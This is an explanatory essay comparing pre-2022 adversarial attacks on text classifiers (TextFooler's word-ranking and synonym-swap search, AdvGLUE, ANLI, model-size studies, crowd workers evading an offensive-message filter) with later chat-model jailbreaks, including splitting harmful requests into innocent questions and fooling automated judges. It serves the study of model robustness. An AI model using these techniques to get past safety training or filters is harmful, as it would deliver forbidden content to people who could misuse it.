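# Whether text robustness results from before chat assistants predicted jailbreaks

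## Flipping a label and obtaining a forbidden answer

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine learning model fail. Much of the early research concerned image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a model name the wrong object. From about 2017, researchers increasingly turned to text and found that swapping a few words in a sentence could make a text classifier assign the wrong label. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users of chat assistants found prompts, soon known as jailbreaks, that obtained answers the assistants had been trained to refuse. Whether the earlier results gave good reason to expect jailbreaks depends first on how similar the two problems are.

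### The models under attack

The text attacks of 2017 to 2022 mostly targeted classifiers, which assign a text one label from a short, fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. By 2019, developers commonly built classifiers from a pretrained model such as BERT, which Google researchers had introduced the year before. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. Developers then train it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) attacked a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. A film-review classifier built on BERT can only choose between "positive" and "negative" and cannot decline to answer.

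A chat model also starts from pretraining, in its case on predicting the next word. Pretraining alone produces a poor assistant. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons: internet text probably contains few instructions paired with answers, so the model does not reliably do what users ask, and the model reproduces the bias and abuse in that text. Developers therefore tune it on tasks phrased as instructions, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety training uses such methods to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The model may still hold the information it refuses to give out, so a jailbreak may be able to extract it.

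### Two threat models

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. For label flipping, the usual statement fits on one line. Let F be the classifier, x the original text and x′ the edited one. Jin and colleagues, whose attack program bears the name TextFooler, count x′ as a valid adversarial example if

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε.

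Sim scores how close two texts are, mainly in meaning, from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker may accept. The label must change while the meaning stays the same, so if the old label was right, the new one is wrong.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from a BERT model trained on film reviews. The reviewer grants that the film may please people who enjoy blaring pop songs, but expects young science fiction fans to "stomp away in disgust". BERT classified the review as negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%. Morris's program then replaced "however" with "still" and "disgust" with "horror". BERT classified the new version as positive, again at 100%, although it is still clearly a bad review. A separate similarity model scored the two versions at 0.96. Papers on flipping the labels of BERT classifiers continue to appear, such as *RL-ATTACK*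 (2026).

Without the similarity condition, the attacker could replace a negative review with a positive one, and the classifier would be right to change its label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same point about images, noting that swapping a cat for a dog is not an interesting attack. The correct answer depends on the input, so there has to be a limit on how the attacker can change it.

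In a jailbreak nothing does. Suppose a user wants working instructions for building a dangerous weapon. The model refuses the plain request. The user may then send any text whatever, at any length and over several messages, and succeeds if a reply supplies the instructions. Those instructions are forbidden no matter which prompt drew them out, so the prompt's resemblance to some original is beside the point. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, write the common version of the attacker's goal as

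J(M(x′), x) = 1.

Here M is the chat model, x is the forbidden request stated plainly, x′ is the prompt the attacker sends instead with the same intent, and M(x′) is the reply. J is a judge, often another language model, that returns 1 if it classifies the reply as unsafe given the request and 0 otherwise.

| | Label flipping | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A classifier with a fixed list of labels | A chat model that writes free text |
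| Attacker's aim | A wrong label | A reply that carries out a forbidden request |
| What the attacker may send | An edited text x′ with Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε | Any text |
| Test of success | F(x′) ≠ F(x), within the similarity limit | J(M(x′), x) = 1 |

In both fields, attackers vary in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

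Both fields also report an attack success rate, which is the share of inputs the model handled correctly before the attack but fails on afterward. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack flips 81 of those, the rate is 90%. For a chat model, the inputs are forbidden requests, and handling one correctly means refusing it. Because the rate counts different events in each field, a 90% rate against both BERT and a chat model is little evidence that the two attacks were equally difficult or harmful.

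### More freedom, and a harder target

Dropping the similarity limit helps the attacker, because a jailbreaker can send any text, including the light edits to which a label flipper is roughly confined. Rando and colleagues describe the older limit, as researchers applied it to images, as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. A model that fails when the attacker is tightly restricted can't be considered safe without those restrictions.

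The jailbreaker's goal, however, is far more demanding than flipping a label. A classifier with two labels can make only one mistake on a given input, and that is the mistake the attacker wants. A jailbreaker needs a particular text, perhaps several hundred words long, with the important details correct, so nearly everything a chat model could write is useless to them.

The difference also affects the search for attacks. An attack program aimed at a classifier can try to lower the model's score for the correct label. No such score exists for "a complete and accurate answer to this forbidden question", and Rando and colleagues note that researchers have optimised stand-ins instead, such as the chance that a reply opens with words of agreement. They judged in 2025 that human experts still found stronger jailbreaks than automated methods did. The jailbreaker therefore has a much larger space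 to search and a poorer measure of progress. The label-flipping results could not show in 2021 which of these would matter more.

### Refusal as a yes-or-no label

One can argue that obtaining a forbidden answer is no more demanding than flipping a label. A safety-trained chat model has to decide whether to answer or refuse each prompt x. Call that decision R(x). A jailbreak rewords a request that the model would refuse, keeping the intent the same, until R changes from "refuse" to "answer". This is the label-flipping formula with "same intent" replacing the condition Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε. Once the decision has changed, the model writes the long, specific answer as skillfully as it would for any other request, so the attacker only has to change that one decision. If this is right, the results on BERT should carry over to jailbreaks almost unchanged.

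The argument has some merit. Using an agreeable opening as a stand-in for the forbidden answer makes sense only if the first few words determine much of the rest of the reply. Developers also place guard classifiers around chat models. These separate programs label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe, and the older threat model applies to them almost unchanged.

It fails in several places, though, most often because a reply can avoid refusing and still be worthless. It can be vague, omit the step that matters, or be wrong. Rando and colleagues report that many automatic judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. They add that people without expertise have trouble telling whether bomb-making instructions would work. If a model answers 50 of 100 disguised requests and a specialist finds 20 of the answers usable, a judge that looks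 for refusals will report a success rate of 50% instead of 20%.

An attacker can also get what they want without the model mislabeling any single prompt. Rando and colleagues mention harmful requests that a user splits into innocent-looking questions. The model is right to answer each question, but the combined answers are harmful. The model can also make a wrong decision that doesn't help the attacker. A user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it may well get harmful text back, but learns nothing from it.

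Finally, the label is less clear-cut for jailbreaks. Most readers will agree that a review in which fans stomp out is negative, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and two developers may disagree about which answers are harmful.

The comparison with classifiers therefore covers only the part of a jailbreak in which the model decides whether to answer. A study's numbers are reasonably comparable to the older ones if it scores chat models by whether they refuse, but much less so if it scores them by whether the answer would be useful to an attacker.

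### Judging success

Rando and colleagues argue from these difficulties that research on attacks and defences for language models now deals with problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier classifier problems, which were never solved either. Much of the trouble comes from automatic judges, which fall short of human judgement and which an attacker may be able to fool. A defence that filters replies with a system similar to the judge can score almost perfectly on a test while missing the same cases the judge misses. According to Boreiko and colleagues, a judge that detected every jailbreak would be equivalent to a solution to the jailbreak problem.

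Companies also change their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat a measurement. A defence can reach a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so a fair test must also check whether the model is still useful.

All this is persuasive about chat models, but it makes the older work sound tidier than it was. Sim is usually a model too, and it makes mistakes. In one of Morris's examples, the attack changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The similarity model scored the pair at 0.93, high enough to pass as a valid attack, even though the classifier had changed its answer because the meaning had changed. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues examined two leading synonym-swapping attacks and found that the edits often altered the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors.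 They also found that the field had no shared definition of a successful attack. Morris cites human ratings under which such attacks, including TextFooler, preserved meaning only about 65% of the time. Some of the reported flips were therefore not classifier failures, so high success rates from those years are overstated.

Rando and colleagues argue that even stating what a chat model must never produce is difficult, because the same knowledge can take a great many forms, including the innocent-looking questions above. They are responding to some researchers' more hopeful view of jailbreaks. On that view, an image classifier has to be right in every context, labelling guacamole as guacamole and never labelling a cat that way, while a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, which looks like a simpler rule to enforce. The response counters the claim that the problem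 is easy, but it does not show that a chat model must be harder to protect than a classifier.

### Critics of the similarity limit

Some researchers had objected to the similarity limit years before anyone needed to drop it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real-world attackers would be bound by it. They were writing mainly about images, where well over fifty papers had adopted nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random example and may alter it only slightly. They sorted attackers by what they may submit. Under the strictest rule, the altered input must be indistinguishable from the original. Under looser rules, the input need only keep its content, look unsuspicious, or carry some payload, as a spam email must carry its advertisement. Under the loosest, the attacker may submit anything.

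Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling real case at the strict end, where the change to an input must be imperceptible. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright detector can visibly crop the picture because viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. A common example in the literature was a stop sign with subtle markings that deceive a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues observed that knocking the sign over is easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

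Part of this criticism does not apply to synonym swapping, which must preserve the meaning of a text but need not be invisible. But in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) made a similar criticism of text research. They wrote that papers claiming to be about security mostly tested tasks unrelated to it, such as judging the sentiment of reviews, and added restrictions that no real attacker would follow. Someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter wants the abuse to reach its target and does not care whether the text looks edited. Crude edits of the kind real attackers use were easier to make than the academic ones and, in the paper's example, preserved the hostile meaning better. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a survey of 378 participants, found that existing methods were also impractical where people do read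 the text.

Limiting perturbations to small changes gave researchers a problem they could state exactly and use to compare results. Rando and colleagues still recommend well-defined problems of this kind for scientific work, though the critics objected to calling this one security.

The critics came closer than the attack papers to describing the attackers who followed. Like the spammer, a jailbreaker writes freely and has particular content to get through. Carlini and colleagues observe that a user attacking a chatbot doesn't need stealth, though a third party who hides instructions in someone else's email may face stricter constraints. Gilmer and colleagues still assumed that a successful attack meant a labelling error, but they cautioned that if an attacker could reach the goal more easily without one, the framework might leave out something important about that system. Splitting a harmful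 request into harmless questions gives a jailbreaker an easier route that requires no such error.

### Four claims to test

Four claims from the older literature bear on chat models.

1. Models stay breakable in the worst case. Worst-case robustness is how well a model holds up against the most damaging input the rules allow, and a model can do very well on ordinary inputs while having little of it.

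2. Size alone does not fix this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", on the ground that attackers could often reduce even systems of superhuman accuracy to the level of guessing. A reader who accepted that would not have counted on larger and more accurate models to be safer ones.

3. Scores on adversarial text show which models are safer. This asks the most of the older work, because a ranking based on wrong labels would have to match a ranking based on forbidden answers.

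4. Defences fail against attacks they were not trained on. The main defence was adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs together with the correct responses. Defences more generally had a poor record: by 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, three follow-up papers had shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than first reported.

Hardly any of the researchers who produced these results made forecasts about chat assistants, so saying that their work predicted jailbreaks can only mean that it gave careful readers reason to expect them. Hindsight makes that standard too easy to meet, since almost any broad warning about fragile models looks wise after a failure. The work should therefore be judged on whether it identified the reason for the failure as well as the outcome. If a classifier fails because it relies too heavily on a few words, and a chat model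 fails because a user has talked it into playing a part, both show that models are still breakable, but the first failure gave little reason to expect the second.

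## Model size and text attacks before chat assistants

The evidence that size alone does not make a language model robust comes mainly from attacks on BERT and its successors between 2019 and 2022. BERT was far larger and more accurate than earlier text classifiers, and Jin and colleagues noted that it had seemed robust by comparison. They used their attack program, TextFooler, to show that it was not. There is strong evidence that attacks still worked on larger models, but much weaker evidence that they worked as easily as on smaller ones, and some results suggest that larger models were harder to attack.

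### How TextFooler searches

TextFooler is a black-box attack that relies only on the classifier's label and its confidence in that label.

The program begins by finding out which words the classifier depends on. It deletes each word in turn and records how far confidence in the correct label drops. Write F_Y(x) for the classifier's confidence in the correct label Y on the text x, and x∖w for the text without the word w. The importance of w is then

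I(w) = F_Y(x) − F_Y(x∖w).

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a review is negative, but only 60% confident after the word "disgust" is deleted. The word's score is the difference, 0.35. If deleting a word changes the label, the program also adds the rise in confidence in the new label to the word's score, which puts such words near the top of the list. It then removes very common words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them often makes the sentence ungrammatical.

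Next the program takes the most important word and collects up to 50 near-synonyms from a table of word vectors, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to measure how close the new sentence is to the old one. It drops candidates that fall below the similarity threshold, and the classifier labels the sentences that remain. If any candidate changes the label, the program keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it makes the swap that lowers the classifier's confidence most and goes on to the next word. The attack fails if the program runs out of words before the label changes.

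In one review, TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier's label changed. The quality of such edits depends a good deal on TextFooler's similarity check. In a review that called some computer-animated faces "expressive", the program replaced that word with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off.

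The ranking step causes most of the drop in accuracy. Jin and colleagues tried replacing randomly chosen words instead, keeping the share of changed words the same. BERT then kept 68.3% accuracy on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% when the program chose the words. On news topics the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%. A model can therefore handle random rewording fairly well and still fail on most inputs when the rewording is targeted at it.

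TextFooler never revises an earlier word swap, so it can miss edits that would have worked. As long as its edits are valid, a model's accuracy under the attack is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, and a better search could produce a lower accuracy.

### BERT beside smaller models

Jin and colleagues compared BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, with two older designs, WordCNN and WordLSTM. WordCNN scans a text for short patterns of words. WordLSTM reads the text in order, and the version they tested had one layer of 150 units, compared with 12 layers of 768 units in BERT-base. The researchers attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset.

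| Accuracy before → after attack (%) | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 |
| AG News (news topics) | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 |
| Fake news detection | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 |

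Under Jin and colleagues' attack, BERT lost most of its accuracy on every dataset, but the older models, WordCNN and WordLSTM, lost a little more. On IMDB, the attack flipped the labels of about 85% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, compared with all of them for WordCNN and nearly all for WordLSTM. A typical IMDB review also took more queries to attack, with 1,134 against BERT and 524 against WordCNN. Jin and colleagues observed that more accurate models were generally harder to attack.

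BERT's advantage on film reviews shrank to almost nothing on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, an entailment dataset built from image captions, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0% under attack, while that of an older model called ESIM fell from 86.5% to 5.1%. On one of the two test sets for the more varied MultiNLI, BERT finished at 9.6%, about two points ahead of ESIM.

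BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters and is three times the size of BERT-base, also lost most of its accuracy under attack. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) describes a method that uses BERT itself to suggest replacement words that suit the surrounding sentence. The attack cut BERT-large's accuracy on three datasets from 98.2%, 97.9% and 86.4% to 12.4%, 8.2% and 13.2%. Comparing these results with TextFooler's results for BERT-base would not show whether the larger size helped, because the attacks differ.

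### Whether the flips were real errors

Some of these flips may not be errors, because an edit can change the right answer. Jin and colleagues had two people check 100 attacked texts from each of two datasets. People gave the edited and original versions the same label for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI sentences. One typical failure the team listed was changing "kid" to "girl" in an entailment example, which can change the correct answer because a sentence about a kid does not establish that the kid is a girl.

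*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* tested nine attacks in a much larger survey, with 378 participants and reviews of up to 50 words. Participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the original texts but only 71.9% of the attacked ones. For two of the attacks, they chose the expected label only 55.4% of the time, not much better than chance. For TextFooler, they chose it 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for the originals. Participants suspected computer involvement in 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, but an odd-looking edit can still leave a review clearly negative.

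TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB by 77.3 points, to 13.6%. If 15% of the successful attacks were invalid and no valid edit could replace them, BERT's accuracy under attack would be roughly 25%. If 28% were invalid, the rate across all nine attacks in the survey, it would be roughly 35%. Even then, BERT would have lost more than half its accuracy, so invalid examples weaken the finding but don't overturn it.

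Edits that change the right answer are a bigger problem for comparisons between models. To change BERT's predictions on AG News, TextFooler altered 22.0% of the words and left an average similarity of 0.57 to the original text. For WordCNN, it altered 15.2% and left a similarity of 0.76. Edits that move the text further from the original seem more likely to change the right answer. If so, some of BERT's apparent failures were not failures, and its lead over WordCNN was larger than the table suggests. The survey only partly supports this. As the share of altered words rose, people thought less of the meaning survived, but they were no less likely to choose the expected label.

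### How AdvGLUE was built and filtered

By 2021 there were many attacks, and researchers tested them on different models under different rules. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a benchmark meant to test them in a consistent way. It uses five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests. The tasks cover sentiment, duplicate questions and several forms of entailment. The AdvGLUE test set has 4,978 examples drawn from 14 attack methods.

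Five of the methods change words, including TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and TextBugger, which adds typos. Five work on whole sentences, by rearranging the grammar or adding distractions such as a random web address. The other four supply examples that people wrote, directly or through templates. Wang and colleagues ran the word-changing and grammar-changing attacks against three stand-in models: a BERT, a RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTas working together. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its pretraining was tuned more carefully and used more text.

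The examples were then filtered. Each one made against one stand-in model also had to fool the other two. Word-level edits could change no more than 15% of the words, and only the sentence-level edits closest to the original in meaning were kept. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example, which was kept if at least four chose the original label. The distractions and human-written examples skipped these steps because they were considered valid by construction or already checked by people.

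For most attacks, the filters removed more than 85% of the examples that had worked. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators, but their breakdown for the word-level attacks does not support this. The automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of those examples, depending on the task, mostly for failing to fool all three stand-in models. An edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be valid. The crowd workers removed only about 10% to 14% of the total.

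However, the workers rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples that reached them, a far worse result than the survey found for TextFooler. The order of the filters may partly explain this. An edit that really turns a positive review into a negative one should make every competent model change its label, so requiring an example to fool all three models favours edits that changed the correct answer. The four-out-of-five rule was also stricter than a single person's judgement. Both studies found many invalid examples, but neither gives an error rate for text attacks as a whole.

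### Six models that differ in more than size

Wang and colleagues used the finished AdvGLUE set to test six standard pretrained models and several trained to resist attacks. The table gives each standard model's average on ordinary GLUE tasks, its average on AdvGLUE, and its accuracy on the part of AdvGLUE taken from ANLI, a set of entailment questions published in 2020.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | ANLI part |
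|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 13.47 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.16 | 41.69 | 26.94 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 16.58 |
| T5-large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 17.10 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.87 | 59.22 | 26.94 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 22.80 |

Every model scores much lower on adversarial text (AdvGLUE) than on ordinary text (GLUE). DeBERTa-large does best on AdvGLUE, but its score still drops by almost 32 points, and BERT-large's drops by 52. ELECTRA-large has the highest GLUE score and the second-lowest AdvGLUE score, so GLUE scores alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a robust model.

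The table doesn't show whether larger models are more or less safe, because no family appears in two sizes. Five of the six models are labeled "large", and the sixth is the XXLarge ALBERT. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large share an architecture but are 16.5 points apart, most likely because they were pretrained differently. An effect of size would be hard to detect among differences that big.

AdvGLUE is also a fixed set of examples, and Wang and colleagues did not run the attacks afresh against each model. DeBERTa's score therefore measures how it performed on text designed to fool BERT and RoBERTa, and the model could do much worse against an attack aimed at it directly. In earlier tests by Jin and colleagues, BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool WordCNN, barely below its ordinary accuracy, but a direct attack reduced its accuracy to 13.6%. AdvGLUE's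 filters favour examples that also fool other models, which reduces this gap but does not eliminate it.

The use of stand-ins also explains why some scores are worse than guessing. BERT-large gets 33.03% on AdvGLUE's sentiment task, where guessing would get about 50%, because the test contains texts chosen for fooling models much like it. Wang and colleagues retrained BERT and RoBERTa before testing them, so the tested copies were not identical to the stand-ins. Part of the 27-point spread between BERT and DeBERTa may simply reflect how much each model differs from the stand-ins.

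Wang and colleagues answered this objection by pointing out that ELECTRA, which was not a stand-in, scored below RoBERTa, which was. This shows that the examples expose weaknesses beyond the models they were made for, but not that the ranking is fair. ELECTRA's average is low because it does very badly on two entailment tasks, scoring 23.03% on one of them. It beats RoBERTa on identifying duplicate questions and on matching questions to sentences that answer them.

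ANLI comes closer to what jailbreakers later did, because people wrote its examples freely. Annotators wrote sentences to fool a model, developers trained a stronger model on the results, and annotators then tried to fool that one. In one example, the premise describes a Slovakian fashion model who has appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia*, and the hypothesis is that she lives in Italy. The premise neither supports nor rules this out, but the stand-in models labelled it a contradiction. All six standard models scored below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. People writing without a synonym table or similarity threshold produced examples that were harder for models than any of the word swaps. The test set has only 193 ANLI examples, though, so small gaps between models on them mean little.

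### Changing size within one family

A proper test of size would use models with the same design and pretraining and vary only the number of parameters. Few of the well-known attack papers did this. *EFSG* (Di Giovanni and Brambilla, 2020) comes fairly close, with an attack that has no original text to preserve. The program starts with a random string of nine words, produces thousands of mutated versions, and breeds from the ones that a classifier rates most confidently as grammatical English. After 125 rounds, it often produces nonsense that BERT classifies as grammatical with near certainty. These strings are almost always ungrammatical, so there is little doubt that BERT is wrong.

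Of the attack sentences reused on other models, 84% fooled BERT-large on the grammar task and 77% on a paraphrase task. RoBERTa-base, which is about a third of the size but has better pretraining, was fooled by 48% and 46%. This is evidence against size as the main source of robustness, but the comparison may overstate RoBERTa's strength. The paper's main experiments evolve sentences against BERT-base, which has the same pretraining as BERT-large, so nonsense that fools one may also fool the other.

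Later, cleaner comparisons give less support to the older claim. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a synonym-swapping attack on five sizes of T5, the Google model family that also appears in AdvGLUE.

| T5 parameters | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 98.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 220 million | 97.7 | 40.8 | 58.2 |
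| 770 million | 99.2 | 74.8 | 24.6 |
| 3 billion | 99.1 | 86.1 | 13.2 |
| 11 billion | 99.2 | 88.2 | 11.1 |

The attack succeeded about five times as often against the smallest model as against the largest. Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed with model size, so better models making fewer mistakes in general doesn't fully explain the difference. The attack also had to replace more of the words in texts given to the larger models, 17.2% at 11 billion parameters compared with 11.9% at 60 million.

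Robustness still depended on more than model size. Attacks succeeded 27.9% of the time against the smallest OPT model, which has 125 million parameters, less than half their success rate against the T5 model with 220 million. Larger OPT and T5 models were more robust than smaller ones, but two sizes of Llama hardly differed. Even the largest T5 model failed on one in nine texts against a single automatic attack method.

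Other later studies also find that larger models are harder to attack, but they differ on how much size helps. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 and found that TextFooler was more successful against the smaller versions. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) reports the same tendency for four BERT models on a dataset of emotions, though all four are smaller than BERT-base. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) found only a tiny effect. Under attack, a two-layer BERT gave exactly the right answer to 11.82% of questions and the 24-layer BERT-large to 14.25%. The paper presents this as evidence that deeper models are better protected, but a gain of 2.4 points is too small to matter when choosing a model for security. The paper also lists F1 scores, which give credit for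 partly correct answers, at about half the exact-match scores. F1 cannot normally be lower than exact match, so these results may be unreliable.

Differences in attack strength may account for some of the disagreement. If an attack defeats nearly every model, they all score near the minimum, which can hide a real difference that a milder attack might reveal. The T5 and question-answering studies also used different tasks and models, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it suggests that whether size helps can't be judged without specifying how strong the attack is.

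Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, examined more than 20 models of different sizes and designs. They found significant gaps even in non-adversarial checks of particular skills, such as handling negation, and concluded that scaling alone did not make models adequately robust. They also found the adversarial attacks easy to thwart and too shallow to probe robustness deeply. If so, surviving one of these attacks is only weak evidence that a large model is robust.

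The T5 family was already in use in 2021, so researchers could have run a comparison of this kind before chat assistants arrived. If such a comparison had been well known, it would have been harder to claim that model size does not help against synonym swapping, though researchers could still have said that size alone does not solve the problem.

### Text that changes without an attacker

Some of the early evidence on model size comes from tests of how much accuracy a model loses on text that differs from its training data but wasn't chosen to fool it. For example, a classifier trained on short professional film reviews may later have to classify long amateur ones. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured this loss on seven datasets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, with models ranging from simple word counts to BERT and RoBERTa.

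Pretraining made models much more robust to text that differed from their training data. After training on long IMDB reviews, one older model dropped 26.3 points when tested on short professional ones, while BERT-base dropped 4.3 and RoBERTa-large 3.4. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples exist for every language model, but argued that some models are more fragile than others. Their results are compatible with TextFooler's because no program had searched their test text for the words that would most reduce a particular model's performance.

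"Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness" reports that larger BERT and ALBERT models did not narrow the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar text, although larger models do narrow it in image recognition. BERT-large lost 5.3 points going from short professional reviews to long amateur ones, while BERT-base lost 4.4. On a task that scored the similarity of sentence pairs, switching from news headlines to another set of news sentences reduced BERT-large's correlation with human scores by 24.7 points and BERT-base's by 17.1.

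A larger model can score higher on both familiar and unfamiliar text even if the gap between the two scores stays the same. On a reading comprehension test, BERT-large's score fell from 67.2 on CNN articles to 59.8 on *Daily Mail* articles, a slightly bigger drop than BERT-base's. But BERT-base scored only 46.7 on the *Daily Mail* articles, so BERT-large was still the better choice for them. BERT-large also did better on unfamiliar film reviews, by about one point, but it did worse on the news-sentence pairs, scoring 63.6 against BERT-base's 69.9.

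Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that the variety of the pretraining text mattered more for robustness than the number of parameters. They pointed to RoBERTa, which was trained on more data than BERT-large and was more robust. They also warned that the amount of text doesn't explain everything, since the word vectors in some of the weaker models were trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT's pretraining used roughly 3 billion.

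*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models when part of the data was noisy and found that the pretrained ones were less robust than traditional models. So by late 2022 the answer depended on the kind of difficulty tested, and none of these results on naturally varying text could show how well a large model would withstand deliberate attacks.

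### What could be said about size in 2022

The common view at the time oversimplified the evidence. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey of the field, describes language models as still fragile to attacks and small changes despite the progress brought by large pretrained models. That description was fair, but the fragility of large models does not prove that increasing model size gives no protection. *Dynabench* (2021) had also already warned that difficult test sets can give unstable results and often contain too few examples to be statistically reliable.

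The models tested were also modest in size. BERT-large was big for a text classifier, but its 340 million parameters were a small fraction of the number in the largest text-generating models of the time. Wang and colleagues left it to future work to test large models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Those models were much closer to the later chat assistants than any model in the AdvGLUE table.

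At most, the evidence showed that pretrained classifiers with up to a few hundred million parameters lost most of their accuracy when an attack was aimed directly at them, with no sign that adding parameters alone would stop this. It was therefore reasonable to expect larger models to remain breakable, but not to assume they would be just as easy to break. The evidence also gave no way to estimate how much harder attacks would become with each increase in size.

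## Early studies that tried to make language models produce harmful text

While some researchers swapped synonyms in film reviews, others attacked language models much as jailbreakers later would. They let people or programs write any input, and most of them counted an attack as successful if the model produced offensive text. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a real incident behind this concern, in which hostile users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers before Microsoft took it down. This research came closer to the later threat model than TextFooler did, but that doesn't settle whether it gave better reasons to expect jailbreaks.

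### People against a filter, then against a chatbot

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked paid online workers to get offensive messages past a classifier, a BERT-base model trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers wrote messages from scratch and scored a point for each one that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Each worker could score up to five points, with two tries at each. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on most of them and had workers try again. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. In a fourth round, workers wrote replies to an existing conversation.

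| Round | What workers wrote | Average score out of 5 | Messages that got through (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single messages | 4.56 | 74.3 |
| 2 | Single messages | 2.56 | 31.1 |
| 3 | Single messages | 1.60 | 18.3 |
| 4 | Replies in a conversation | 2.89 | 76.8 |

Retraining made the classifier much harder to fool with single messages, but adding a conversation undid much of that progress. The size of the setback is uncertain because the two measures, the chance of success per message and the score out of 5, disagree in the fourth round. They agree in the first three rounds, since an 18.3% chance per message and two tries should give about 1.7 points. By the same calculation, the fourth round should have given about 4.7 points, far more than the 2.89 reported.

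The workers beat the classifier by changing what they said. Dinan and colleagues compared 100 of the first-round messages with 100 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. None of the first-round messages contained swearing, compared with 13% of the others, but more of them used negation (23% against 12%) and figurative language (19% against 11%). In the conversation round, one worker answered a person who liked reading more than cooking with "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only in context. A program that swaps one word at a time, as TextFooler does, could not have produced that reply.

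The retrained classifier had learned something specific to these attacks. The researchers scored classifiers by F1, which here combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that were offensive. On the third-round messages, a classifier trained on 2,400 offensive messages written without trying to fool a classifier scored 13.7, while one trained on the same number of successful attacks scored 59.9. However, the classifier trained on attacks scored 78.0 on ordinary Wikipedia comments, compared with 83.3 for the original classifier.

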